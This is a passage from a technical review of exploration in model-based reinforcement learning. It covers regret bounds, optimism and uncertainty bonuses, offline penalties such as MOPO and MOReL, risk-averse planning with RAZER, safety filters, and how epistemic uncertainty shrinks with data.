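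The usual measure of exploration is regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If J(π) is the expected reward of policy π in one episode, π* is the best policy and π_n is the policy used in episode n, the regret after N episodes is

R_N = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_n)].

If the new slot machine really pays nine times out of ten, the greedy agent loses 0.4 coins per play on average, or 400 coins after 1,000 plays and 4,000 after 10,000, so its regret is linear. A sublinear bound means regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, N, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √N, four times as many episodes double the total loss and halve the average.

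An agent with sublinear regret can still have occasional bad episodes, however long it has been learning. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) distinguishes regret from sample complexity, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than a chosen margin. A low value of either does not guarantee a low value of the other.

### Letting the planner choose the outcome

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) shows how greedy planning fails on a simple task. The agent must swing a pendulum upright, but it earns a reward only near the top and receives a penalty for every push. Doing nothing scores zero, while a small push scores below zero. If the model is unsure whether a long sequence of pushes will succeed, the expected reward may not outweigh the penalties, and the greedy agent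 leaves the pendulum hanging.

An optimistic agent would choose the policy and the dynamics together, looking for the pair with the highest reward among all dynamics f that are consistent with the data:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a).

As in OPAX, μ is the predicted mean and βσ is the margin of epistemic uncertainty around it. Searching over all such functions is intractable. But for any f in the range, the ratio η = (f − μ) / (βσ) lies between −1 and 1, so

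f(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a).

Choosing f is therefore the same as choosing η. The policy determines the action in each state, so η depends only on the state and can be treated as an extra part of the action. Curi and colleagues' algorithm, H-UCRL, runs an ordinary greedy planner on this enlarged action. The planner chooses both the motor commands and where the next state falls within the plausible range, but the agent carries out only the motor commands. OPAX uses the same method to seek information instead of task reward.

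All the methods that Curi and colleagues tested solved the pendulum task when there was no action penalty. With a moderate penalty, the greedy agent succeeded only sometimes, and with a higher one, only H-UCRL succeeded. All methods did equally well on two robot-arm tasks with smooth rewards. When the arm was rewarded only near its target, H-UCRL did better, especially with high action penalties. It also learned faster on the half-cheetah, even without action penalties.

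Posterior sampling did poorly in these tests. Curi and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of five networks gives it too few models to sample from. One network may be optimistic about one part of the state space and pessimistic about another, and posterior sampling follows the same network for the whole episode. H-UCRL uses the spread of all five networks' predictions at every step, so it needs accurate ranges only for single-step predictions.

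The drawback of H-UCRL is that it makes the planner's search larger. With q motor commands and p state variables, the planner chooses q + p numbers per step instead of q. A standard simulated humanoid has 21 motor commands and 67 state variables, so a thirty-step plan grows from 630 numbers to 2,640. Models of images can have far more state variables.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a version that needs less computation. It draws several random values of η at each imagined step and keeps the next state with the highest reward. Because it compares immediate rewards, it cannot rank the candidates when they all earn zero, as they would for most of the pendulum's swing.

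Curi and colleagues also prove a regret bound that is sublinear for Gaussian-process models. But the bound grows exponentially with episode length, so it is very loose for long episodes.

### Adding uncertainty to the reward

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid the larger search. Their planner uses the model's mean prediction and maximizes

task reward + λ × epistemic uncertainty,

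summed over the steps of the rollout. With λ = 0 the agent is greedy, and as λ grows it approaches an agent that explores without a task.

This is also a form of optimism, although the planner never chooses a favorable outcome. Let J_μ(π) be the reward the mean model predicts for policy π, and let U(π) be the total uncertainty along the imagined rollout. If λ is large enough, then with high probability

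|J(π) − J_μ(π)| ≤ λ U(π).

For every policy π, including the best one, the score J_μ(π) + λU(π) is therefore at least as high as the policy's true reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest score, so its regret in one episode is at most the gap between that policy's score and its true reward. Sukhija and colleagues show that this gap is at most (2λ + λ²) times the uncertainty along the real trajectory.

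An agent that passes through uncertain states also collects informative data there, so it cannot keep finding high uncertainty forever. Over N episodes, the total is at most on the order of √(ΓN), where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The proof sets λ on the order of √Γ, so the regret is at most on the order of

Γ^(3/2) √N.

For common Gaussian processes, Γ grows slowly with N, so this bound is sublinear. Sukhija and colleagues prove similar bounds for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, and for an agent that learns from one continuous run without resets. They also prove that if the task reward is zero, uncertainty shrinks without optimism about the next state. This fits the OPAX experiments, in which optimism added little.

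The proof makes much the same assumptions about dynamics and noise as OPAX's, and it also requires bounded rewards. For well-behaved noise that is not Gaussian, the bound still grows with √N, but the required weight λ contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. The proof covers the neural networks used in the larger experiments only if their uncertainty estimates are accurate.

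In small tests with Gaussian processes, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL, which did better than greedy planning. On the pendulum, SOMBRL took 30 minutes of computing and H-UCRL took 90. Sukhija and colleagues attribute H-UCRL's weaker results to the difficulty of its search.

They then added the bonus, measured by ensemble disagreement, to existing neural-network agents. With physical states as input, the agent with the bonus did best on every task and solved two tasks with rare rewards on which the greedy agents failed. It also learned to control the humanoid. With images as input, the bonus made little difference on most tasks, but it helped on Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards where Dreamer scored nothing, and on tasks with added action costs. Training five networks instead of one raised the time per 100,000 steps from 9.6 to 13.7 minutes with physical states and from 42 to 46 minutes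 with images.

The hardware test used a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. In simulation, the bonus made no difference when the reward increased over a wide area around the target, but it helped when only positions close to the target earned a reward. On the real car, with the narrower reward, the agent with the bonus learned the maneuver in 20 episodes. Without the bonus, it succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay where it started.

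### Mixing reward and uncertainty

Adding a bonus leaves the estimated task reward at full weight even when the agent has almost no data behind the estimate. Ma and Lee argue that errors in such estimates spread into the agent's longer-term predictions and cause unnecessary exploration. Their agent, EUBRL, therefore uses a weighted average:

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × epistemic uncertainty,

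where P is the current uncertainty divided by its maximum. The table compares the two rules for an action with an estimated reward of 0.6 whose uncertainty is 2/√n after n tries.

| Tries | P | EUBRL's reward | Estimate plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.62 |

After one try, EUBRL gives the estimated reward no weight. Its incentive to explore then fades much faster than the additive bonus does. After 100 tries, the reward it uses is slightly below the estimated reward, so EUBRL is not strictly optimistic. Ma and Lee's proof requires only a weaker condition, which they call quasi-optimism.

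The proof covers environments with a finite number of states S and actions A. After T steps, leaving out logarithmic factors, EUBRL's regret is at most on the order of

√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The first term matches the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve, and it dominates once T exceeds about S³A/(1 − γ). With five states, two actions and γ = 0.99, that takes 25,000 steps. With 400 states it takes about 13 billion, so the optimality result says little about short runs in larger environments. Ma and Lee also prove a near-optimal bound on sample complexity.

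EUBRL was tested on two standard small problems for 1,000 steps each. Actions have random outcomes in Chain and deterministic outcomes in Loop. The table shows the average total reward over 500 runs.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Additive bonus based on variance (VBRB) | 3,465 | – |
| Additive bonus based on visit counts (MBIE-EB) | 3,462 | – |
| Additive bonus based on counts and prior (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
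| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Maximum reward for anything untried (RMAX) | 3,090 | 394 |
| No bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

EUBRL's lead over the two best additive bonuses in Chain is smaller than its standard error of 16, so Chain mainly shows that some bonus helps. EUBRL's advantage was clearer in larger problems. DeepSea is a grid where only one distant corner gives a large reward. Most methods solved the deterministic version, although posterior sampling became less reliable as the grid grew. When Ma and Lee made the rewards and movements random, EUBRL needed fewer episodes than the other methods, and a version with a more exploratory prior solved every run.

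In LazyChain, the agent starts in the middle of a row of states. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and doing nothing carries none. The reward at the left end barely offsets the penalties for getting there, while the reward at the right end more than offsets them, so the agent must take losses before it can discover the better option. EUBRL solved this problem more often and in fewer steps than the algorithms it was compared with, even when much of the movement was random.

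EUBRL can still fail if its prior is confidently wrong. In an example by Ma and Lee, an agent choosing between two slot machines starts out almost certain that the worse one is better. Its uncertainty is low, so it has little incentive to try the other machine, and with high probability it keeps choosing the worse one indefinitely. EUBRL can also fail under a common reward model in which the epistemic estimate depends on how much the observed rewards vary. If they hardly vary, the estimate can fall to zero too early.

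### Choosing the weight

Reward and uncertainty have different units, so the right weight on uncertainty, λ, depends on the task. Sukhija and colleagues tune λ, although their theory gives a formula for it. They set it to 10 in the Gaussian-process tests, and on the car they lowered it steadily from 0.5 to zero over ten episodes. For most neural-network experiments they adjusted it automatically, raising it when the current policy's actions had lower uncertainty than those of a slowly updated copy of the policy.

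If the weight on the exploration bonus is too small, the agent behaves greedily and may settle for the first acceptable option, such as leaving the car parked at the start. If it is too large, the agent keeps exploring after it has learned enough to do the task. Sukhija and colleagues suspect this happened on two image-based tasks where Dreamer learned faster without the bonus. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses larger bonuses than usual and notes that they sustain exploration into later episodes.

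Summing bonuses over many steps can also greatly overestimate a policy's true value, as Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predicted total reward. Adding the standard deviations gives 10, but the standard deviation of the total is only 1, because the variances of independent errors add, giving a total variance of 100 × 0.01 = 1.

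Luis and colleagues therefore compute the variance of the long-term reward itself. Their equation works backward from later states, adding up the uncertainty from each step:

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² × average of U over the next state,

where u(s) is the uncertainty that comes from one step. They prove that U equals the epistemic variance of the policy's value if what the agent learns about one action in one state says nothing about any other, and if no state occurs twice in an episode. The first condition fails for the earlier cart with an unknown speed, whose errors do add up fully. Luis Goncalves (2025), in *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to the whole distribution of values, which improved performance further.

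An agent can also use the uncertainty estimate behind its exploration bonus to decide how much to learn from its model's predictions. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent, MEEE, that uses ensemble disagreement V for both purposes. When MEEE acts in the real environment, it generates several variations of its policy's preferred action and picks the one with the highest estimated value plus a bonus λV. When it trains on imagined transitions, it gives each one a weight that falls from 1 to 0.5 as V rises.

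With λ = 1, MEEE outperformed MBPO, the model-based agent it modifies, on three of four simulated robots and performed about the same on the half-cheetah. When Yao and colleagues removed the cautious weighting and kept the bonus, the agent did about as well as the full version on the humanoid but worse than MBPO on a two-legged walker. With only the weighting, it did well on the walker but poorly on the humanoid. These results come from four runs per task, but they suggest that a bonus can hurt if the agent then trains on bad predictions.

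### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data and cannot try new actions to collect more. This suits settings such as health care, where a bad experiment could harm someone. Optimism is dangerous here because the agent never gets the data that would correct its mistakes. A policy trained inside the model may lead the agent to situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward, and then fail in reality.

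The inequality behind SOMBRL bounds the true reward on both sides:

J_μ(π) − λU(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ J_μ(π) + λU(π).

An agent that can explore maximizes the upper bound on its value estimate, while one that cannot should maximize the lower bound. Luis and colleagues built an agent that can do either by changing a single setting.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on the reward

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

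where u is an upper bound on the model's error. They prove that the policy's true reward is then at least as high as its penalized reward in the model. The learned policy should therefore do nearly as well as the one that produced the recordings, because the model is accurate where that policy went. It can do better if a better policy stays mostly in familiar territory.

Yu and colleagues could not compute such an upper bound, so they used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods like MOPO as ensemble disagreement, but MOPO's formula uses the predicted noise, which is normally an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier three-member example, the penalty u would be 3 for option A, which is noisy but well understood, and only 0.32 for option B, where the members disagree. Yu and colleagues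 acknowledge that their estimate has no guarantee but found it accurate enough in practice. One possible reason is that predicted noise often rises in unfamiliar places too. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) instead penalizes epistemic uncertainty in its version of MOPO for real robots.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest difference between any two members' mean predictions, which is 0.2 for option A and 2 for option B. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state where the agent receives a large negative reward at every remaining step. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty has the advantage of letting the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

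Both methods outperformed the same kind of training without a penalty. MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of 12 standard datasets. In another test, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of running forward. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO and 2,312 for the best recorded run. Kidambi and colleagues found that training without safeguards worked at first, but on several robots performance collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, while MOReL kept improving.

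On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert level, MOReL averaged 64 across the 12 standard datasets and MOPO averaged 37. MOPO scored slightly higher on all four half-cheetah datasets, and MOReL's lead came from the one-legged and two-legged robots. The two methods also train their policies differently, so these scores do not show that disagreement is the better penalty.

Neither penalty can make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced data from a partly trained policy with the same amount of data from random behavior, MOReL's score on the half-cheetah task fell from 6,028 to 2,698.

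## How does a planner handle noise and danger while it explores?

A planner can seek epistemic uncertainty and avoid aleatoric uncertainty by giving them opposite signs in the score it assigns to each plan. A few visits to an unfamiliar place remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but noise can spoil a plan on every visit. Neither estimate measures danger, and a region the agent has never entered, which offers the most to learn, may contain a cliff. A planner therefore also needs a definition of failure, and methods differ in how far they let the agent go into unfamiliar regions.

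### A cost with three extra terms

RAZER, the planner that Vlastelica and colleagues built on their PETSUS estimates, combines all of this in one formula. It first appeared at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, in *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2022), and the team reposted it in 2023 as *Mind the Uncertainty*. Like PETS, RAZER learns a probabilistic ensemble and searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

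task cost + w_A Σ σ_A − w_E Σ σ_E + w_S Σ [P(unsafe) > δ].

The sums run over the steps of the plan. σ_A is the standard deviation of the predicted noise, σ_E is the square root of the ensemble's disagreement, and w_A and w_E are weights the user sets. The bracket equals 1 if the predicted probability of being in an unsafe state at that step exceeds a tolerance δ, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_S is so large that the planner avoids plans with steps that exceed this tolerance whenever it finds an alternative.

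With w_A = w_E = 1, the earlier option A, which is noisy but well understood, adds 3 − 0.08 = 2.92 to the cost. Option B, where the members disagree and the noise is small, adds 0.32 − 0.82 = −0.50, so the planner tries B. As the agent collects data on B, the disagreement fades and B's contribution rises to about 0.32, while A's stays close to 3. Expected information gain would also rank B above A at first, because noise makes observations less informative. But once the agent had learned both options, the gain would be zero for both and would give the planner no reason to avoid A.

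Vlastelica and colleagues measure both uncertainties in the state rather than in the task cost, so that the agent learns a model it can reuse for other tasks. They concede that this choice is hardest to justify for the noise penalty, which assumes that noisy states are hard to control. If a state variable fluctuates but doesn't affect the task, the penalty still steers RAZER away from it, at the expense of the task.

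The safety term combines the two uncertainties. At each step, RAZER fits a Gaussian to the particles and computes how much of it lies in the forbidden region. If a robot expects to stop one metre from an edge, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres from noise and 0.4 metres from model disagreement, the combined standard deviation is 0.5 metres and the probability of going over the edge is 2.3%. Noise alone would give 0.04%. With a tolerance of 1%, the planner rejects the plan only if it counts both uncertainties. It should count both, because a fall does the same damage whichever one caused it.

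The check can still underestimate risk many steps ahead. RAZER's particles switch between ensemble members at every step, as in TS1, so errors that would build up in reality partly cancel out in the rollout. In the earlier example of the cart with an unknown speed, switching cut the variance after ten steps to a tenth of its correct value.

### Three bridges over lava

Vlastelica and colleagues designed a simulated maze, BridgeMaze, to study the bonus and the penalty separately. A cube must cross one of three bridges over lava to get from a platform on the left to one on the right. The upper bridge is the safest because it has walls, but it is also the longest. The lower bridge is shorter and has no walls. The middle bridge is the shortest, but strong sideways winds blow at random and can push the cube off.

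In the first test, on data collection, PETS found a route over the lower bridge and kept using it, so it stopped reaching new parts of the maze. RAZER found the same route, then visited much of the rest of the maze, and covered more of it when the bonus had a larger weight. The bonus has to exclude noise, or the middle bridge would become a noisy TV, attracting the planner with randomness it can't learn to predict.

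For the second test, both planners used the same model, trained on data that RAZER had collected with the bonus. PETS now sometimes attempted the middle bridge, and it reached the goal in only 58% of 50 runs. PETS averages the cost over its particles, so it accounts for a fall only if at least one particle falls. With twenty particles, a plan with a 3% chance of a fall would show no falls more than half the time. RAZER estimates the risk from the predicted variance, so it can penalize a dangerous plan even when no particle falls. Raising the weight on the noise penalty increased the success rate to as much as 96%. At still higher weights, the penalty slowed the cube down and its reward dropped.

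The penalty works only where the model has learned how large the noise is, so it depends on the bonus to gather that data. With too little data, the agent may avoid harmless places whose noise it overestimates, or enter dangerous ones whose noise it underestimates. The success rates come from planning with a model that had already explored, so they do not count falls into lava during exploration, which are harmless in simulation but could break a real robot the first time.

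### Noise and safety limits on robots

The half-cheetah experiment came closest to realistic conditions, because the agent learned its model from scratch. Vlastelica and colleagues added random disturbances whenever the robot ran faster than a set speed. Without the noise penalty, the planner mostly ignored the disturbances, so the robot sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than with the penalty. They then placed an invisible ceiling above the robot. PETS and RAZER had the same large cost for touching the ceiling, but PETS violated the limit far more often because it reacted only to particles that hit the ceiling.

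In the remaining two experiments, the planner used several copies of the true simulator, each with its own random noise, instead of a learned model. There was therefore no epistemic uncertainty, and the results concern only planning under noise.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a box across a table while noise disturbed its grip over most of the distance. The shortest path was to lift the box at once and move it straight to the target, but RAZER slid it along the table and lifted it only beyond the noisy area. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. In another experiment, Solo8, a four-legged robot, had to stand up and lean towards a target without touching a fragile object. RAZER almost always avoided the object, unlike PETS, but followed the target slightly less accurately.

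### Exploring under supervision, then driving with care

Another way to avoid the conflict is to explore first and be careful later. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, using a simulated off-road car and an ensemble of five networks. While exploring, the planner minimized a driving cost minus the Jensen-Rényi divergence between the networks' predictions, the same score that MAX uses. The car drove on a large flat area in 30-second trials. The researchers assumed that a human supervisor would take over before the car left the area or got into danger, so the planner's own caution played little part in this phase.

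They compared their method with three others: adding random noise to the controls, looking only one step ahead, and seeking total uncertainty, measured by the spread of samples drawn from the members. After every round of training, they tested the models on a race track with five sharp curves, which the car could take at speed only by drifting.

The model trained with Kim and colleagues' method improved steadily and completed the most laps. The model trained with total uncertainty improved at first but got worse after about 100 rounds. The researchers suggest that sensor noise made ordinary driving look uncertain, so the car kept collecting more of it, and the model fit that data at the expense of rarer, more important manoeuvres. Random controls covered about as large a volume of states and actions as Kim and colleagues' method but missed high-speed drifting, so the volume explored was a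 poor guide to how well the car could drive. Every method ran with the same single random seed, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Once exploration ends, the sign flips and the planner pays for uncertainty. Kim and colleagues now penalize the total, including the noise, because the model will not learn any more and an unpredictable outcome is undesirable whatever its source. On a rough off-road course, they compared several penalties:

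- With no penalty, the car drove over large bumps and overturned.
- With a penalty proportional to the uncertainty, it avoided some bumps but still hit the largest.
- When they added a large fixed cost above an uncertainty threshold, equal to the cost of leaving the track, it slowed down and drove around that bump. Its peak roll rate was 1.56 radians per second, compared with 2.46 without a penalty.

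### Uncertain places and dangerous places

The off-road car could use uncertainty as a warning because the large bumps were both dangerous and hard to predict, but danger and unpredictability do not always coincide. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to cross a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with 32 laser beams. The planner minimized the distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. Without the risk term, the robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes. Penalizing ensemble disagreement raised the collision rate to 34% at the highest weight.

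Disagreement was high where the laser readings were ambiguous or data were scarce, and it correlated only weakly with closeness to a collision (about 0.11). Penalizing disagreement therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, some of which were narrow passages near obstacles. Penalizing short predicted laser distances cut collisions to 1%, and penalizing the output of a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%.

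If the episodes are treated as independent, the rise from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors, so the experiment shows more clearly that the penalty did not help than that it did harm. The planner also had no other term for obstacles, so a penalty for being close to them was bound to do better. Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent cannot see everything that matters and where costs jump suddenly, as in a crash. Still, an obstacle that the model predicts perfectly is just as dangerous to hit, which is why RAZER defines its forbidden region separately from its uncertainty terms.

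### Keeping the noise and stopping at the unknown

When an agent trains a policy on imagined rollouts, the rollouts should include realistic noise so that the policy learns to withstand it, but the policy should not learn from the model's mistakes. Ordinary trajectory sampling mixes the ensemble members' disagreement into the noise. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such rollouts soon become much more spread out than real trajectories. Their method, Infoprop, removes the disagreement from the rollouts but keeps the noise.

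For one quantity in the state, Infoprop works as follows at every step:

1. It combines the members' Gaussians into one estimate of the real outcome, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. The combined mean is m and the combined noise variance is v.
2. It computes the epistemic variance e, which is the average squared distance of the members' means from m.
3. It draws a sample x from a randomly chosen member, as PETS does.
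4. It treats x as a noisy reading of the real next state. With K = v / (v + e), its best guess is m + K(x − m), with a remaining variance of (1 − K)v, and it draws the next state from that distribution.

Averaged over all samples x, the next state has mean m and variance K²(v + e) + (1 − K)v = v, which is the variance of the noise alone. The variance remaining for a given x, (1 − K)v, measures how much information about the real outcome is lost to the model's error.

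| | Option A | Option B | Option B with almost no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance v | 9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Epistemic variance e | 0.007 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| K | 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.0015 |
| Remaining variance (1 − K)v | 0.007 | 0.087 | 0.001 |

Infoprop computes the entropy of the remaining uncertainty and ends the rollout if a single step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the recorded data, or if small losses over a long rollout add up to more than 100 times the loss of a very accurate step. By this measure, the model is more trustworthy for option A than for B, although A is far noisier.

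The last column shows a possible weakness in the rule. The remaining variance can never exceed the predicted noise, so the rule could treat the model as reliable where its members disagree strongly but each predicts almost no noise. K itself avoids this problem because it falls towards zero there.

In tests on a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop's rollouts could run for up to 100 steps and still resemble real data. MBPO's 11-step rollouts gave widely scattered predictions, and the earlier stopping rule of Frauenknecht and colleagues allowed at most 10 steps. On several simulated robots, agents trained with Infoprop did as well as or better than those trained with the earlier rule, and clearly better than those trained with MBPO. However, learning became unstable on the humanoid, probably because the value estimates overfitted to the imagined data.

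The group has since used the method on hardware. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), a small self-balancing unicycle robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and beat a conventional model predictive controller. Stopping rollouts also matters in simpler methods. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner beat its baseline on a robot-arm task when it ended rollouts once two ensemble members' predictions differed too much, but it did worse than the baseline without that cutoff.

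### Treating the unknown as a failure

A cutoff protects the policy from bad predictions but does not stop the agent from entering unknown places in the real world. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard against this with a method called Dyna-SAuR, which trains two policies. One pursues the task, and the other is a safety filter that replaces each dangerous action with the closest acceptable one. For a cart balancing a pole, each action is a push to the left or right. The filter allows almost any push when the pole is near upright, but as the pole tilts further it allows only pushes that can still keep it from falling.

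The filter learns entirely in Infoprop rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays both safe and inside the region where the model is reliable, and −100 for leaving that region or reaching a failure state. A small penalty discourages it from restricting actions more than necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99, the filter's expected total reward lies between −100 for failing immediately and 100 for never failing. A value of 90 implies that the agent will go at least 298 steps on average before failing, as long as the model is right.

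Dyna-SAuR puts safety ahead of learning by treating the unknown as dangerous until data show otherwise. After each round, the agent retrains the model on the new data. This expands the reliable region, so the next filter can allow more. The agent gets no bonus for uncertainty. It explores around the region it already knows through random variations in its actions, and the region spreads from there.

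Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to stop close to the end of its track and on a two-legged walker with limits on its height and tilt. Over ten runs per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods, and it never failed more than once per run on the cart. It matched or exceeded the task performance of the two methods designed for safety. The third, Infoprop without a filter, earned the most reward but failed often.

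These counts leave out the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs to build its first filter. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, using a noisy controller with no safety limits. They gave the other methods the same number of practice steps before counting failures, so the comparison is fair, but a physical robot would need a safe source for that data. The filter also gives no guarantee. In a check on the cart, every prediction inside the reliable region had a small error, but if all the ensemble members shared a mistake somewhere, the filter would wrongly count that place as known.

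*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, UPSi, which checks each action by planning instead of learning a filter. Before the agent acts, UPSi searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. For every outcome the noise could produce, the sequence must keep the agent within the safety limits and within the region where the model is reliable, and it must end somewhere the agent can remain safe. UPSi judges reliability by the average of K over the state's quantities, so it would reject option B however little noise the members predicted. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted range of outcomes contains all the real ones if the model is unbiased and does not underestimate the noise within the reliable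 region. In experiments, a simplified version of UPSi made exploration substantially safer than earlier filters with neural-network models did, and performed on a par with MBPO.

This caution slows exploration. Dyna-SAuR's reliable region expanded a great deal on the cart, whose state has four variables, and performance rose with it. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the region grew less and performance stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues suggest adding active exploration of the dynamics, which would bring back a bonus for epistemic uncertainty while the filter still limits how far the agent can follow it.

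## Does epistemic uncertainty shrink as data accumulates?

In theory, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, provided that the data cover the relevant states and actions and the model can represent the true dynamics. Ensemble disagreement, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, also fell towards zero in the experiment that tested it most directly, even where outcomes were random. But falling disagreement doesn't prove that the model has learned the true dynamics, because ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer, and larger networks tend to disagree less even without extra data. In some image classifiers trained on few examples, the estimate rises as data are added.

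### The rate for one unknown number

Suppose a robot is learning how far a push moves a box on average. Its belief about the average is Gaussian with variance τ², and each push adds noise with a known variance σ². Every push adds 1/σ² to the precision of the belief, which is the inverse of its variance. After n pushes, the epistemic variance is

1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

Once n is large, the starting belief hardly matters and the variance is about σ²/n. The table starts from τ² = 1.

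| Noise variance | After 1 push | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |

Noise slows the decline in epistemic uncertainty but does not stop it. With ten times the noise variance, the robot needs ten times as many pushes to reach the same certainty.

The expected information gain from the next push also falls, and after many pushes it hardly depends on the noise. The earlier formula, ½ ln(1 + σ_e² / σ_a²), gives about 1/(2n) nats once the epistemic variance is close to σ_a²/n. After 100 pushes the gain is 0.0050 nats for a noise variance of 0.1 and 0.0045 for a noise variance of 10, although the epistemic variances still differ by a factor of about 90. An agent that always goes where disagreement is highest would therefore eventually visit the noisier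 place about 100 times for each visit to the quieter one, while an agent that follows information gain would visit the two about equally often.

If each member of a bootstrapped ensemble averages the outcomes in its own sample, the variance of the members' predictions is about σ²/n. By this estimate, option A from the earlier three-member example, with a noise variance of 9 and a disagreement of 0.007, has been tried around a thousand times. Neural networks do more than average, so this rate is only a guide to how their disagreement should shrink.

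### The proof for unknown dynamics

Caron and colleagues' proof that information gain falls to zero covers the usual case, in which an agent has to learn a whole function rather than one number. They assume that the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, and that the agent has a prior over both f and the noise variance. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz, which gives conditions under which a posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. As the posterior concentrates on the true dynamics, each new observation changes it less, so the information gain falls to zero.

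Schwartz's theorem has two conditions. The prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true dynamics, however small. There must also be statistical tests that distinguish the true dynamics from the alternatives, with an error rate that falls exponentially as data arrive. Caron and colleagues call both conditions mild, but the second depends on where the agent goes. In Young's two-room example, it fails if the agent never enters the second room, because nothing in the first reveals the position of the hidden switch. So the theorem guarantees that curiosity about the dynamics runs out if the data can identify the dynamics, but not that an agent will collect such data.

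The speed depends on how complicated the function is. For Gaussian-process models, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of state and action variables and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. Halving the uncertainty thus takes 2^(2 + d/α) times as much data. With α = 2 and two variables, that is eight times as much. With α = 2 and twenty variables, it is 4,096 times as much, so for a robot with many joints "converges to zero" may describe nothing that happens in its lifetime. Real dynamics may be easier than this worst case, because many variables hardly affect one another.

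The rate assumes data collected without a plan. Caron and colleagues cite results where choosing the data speeds up learning, though sometimes only slightly. For functions made of flat pieces with jumps between them, the rate improves from n^(−1/d) to n^(−1/(d−1)). With ten variables (d = 10), the exponent changes from −0.100 to −0.111.

### Predictable and random digits

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) provides the clearest test of whether disagreement shrinks under noise. Its agent trains a bootstrapped ensemble of five networks to predict compact features of the next image instead of its pixels. PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, trains a policy to maximize the networks' disagreement.

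None of the five networks predicts how noisy an outcome is. A network that minimizes squared error over random outcomes learns their average. Given enough data, all five should learn the same average and stop disagreeing, even though each still gets almost every individual outcome wrong. Prediction error therefore stays high, so an agent rewarded for it keeps seeking out random outcomes, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

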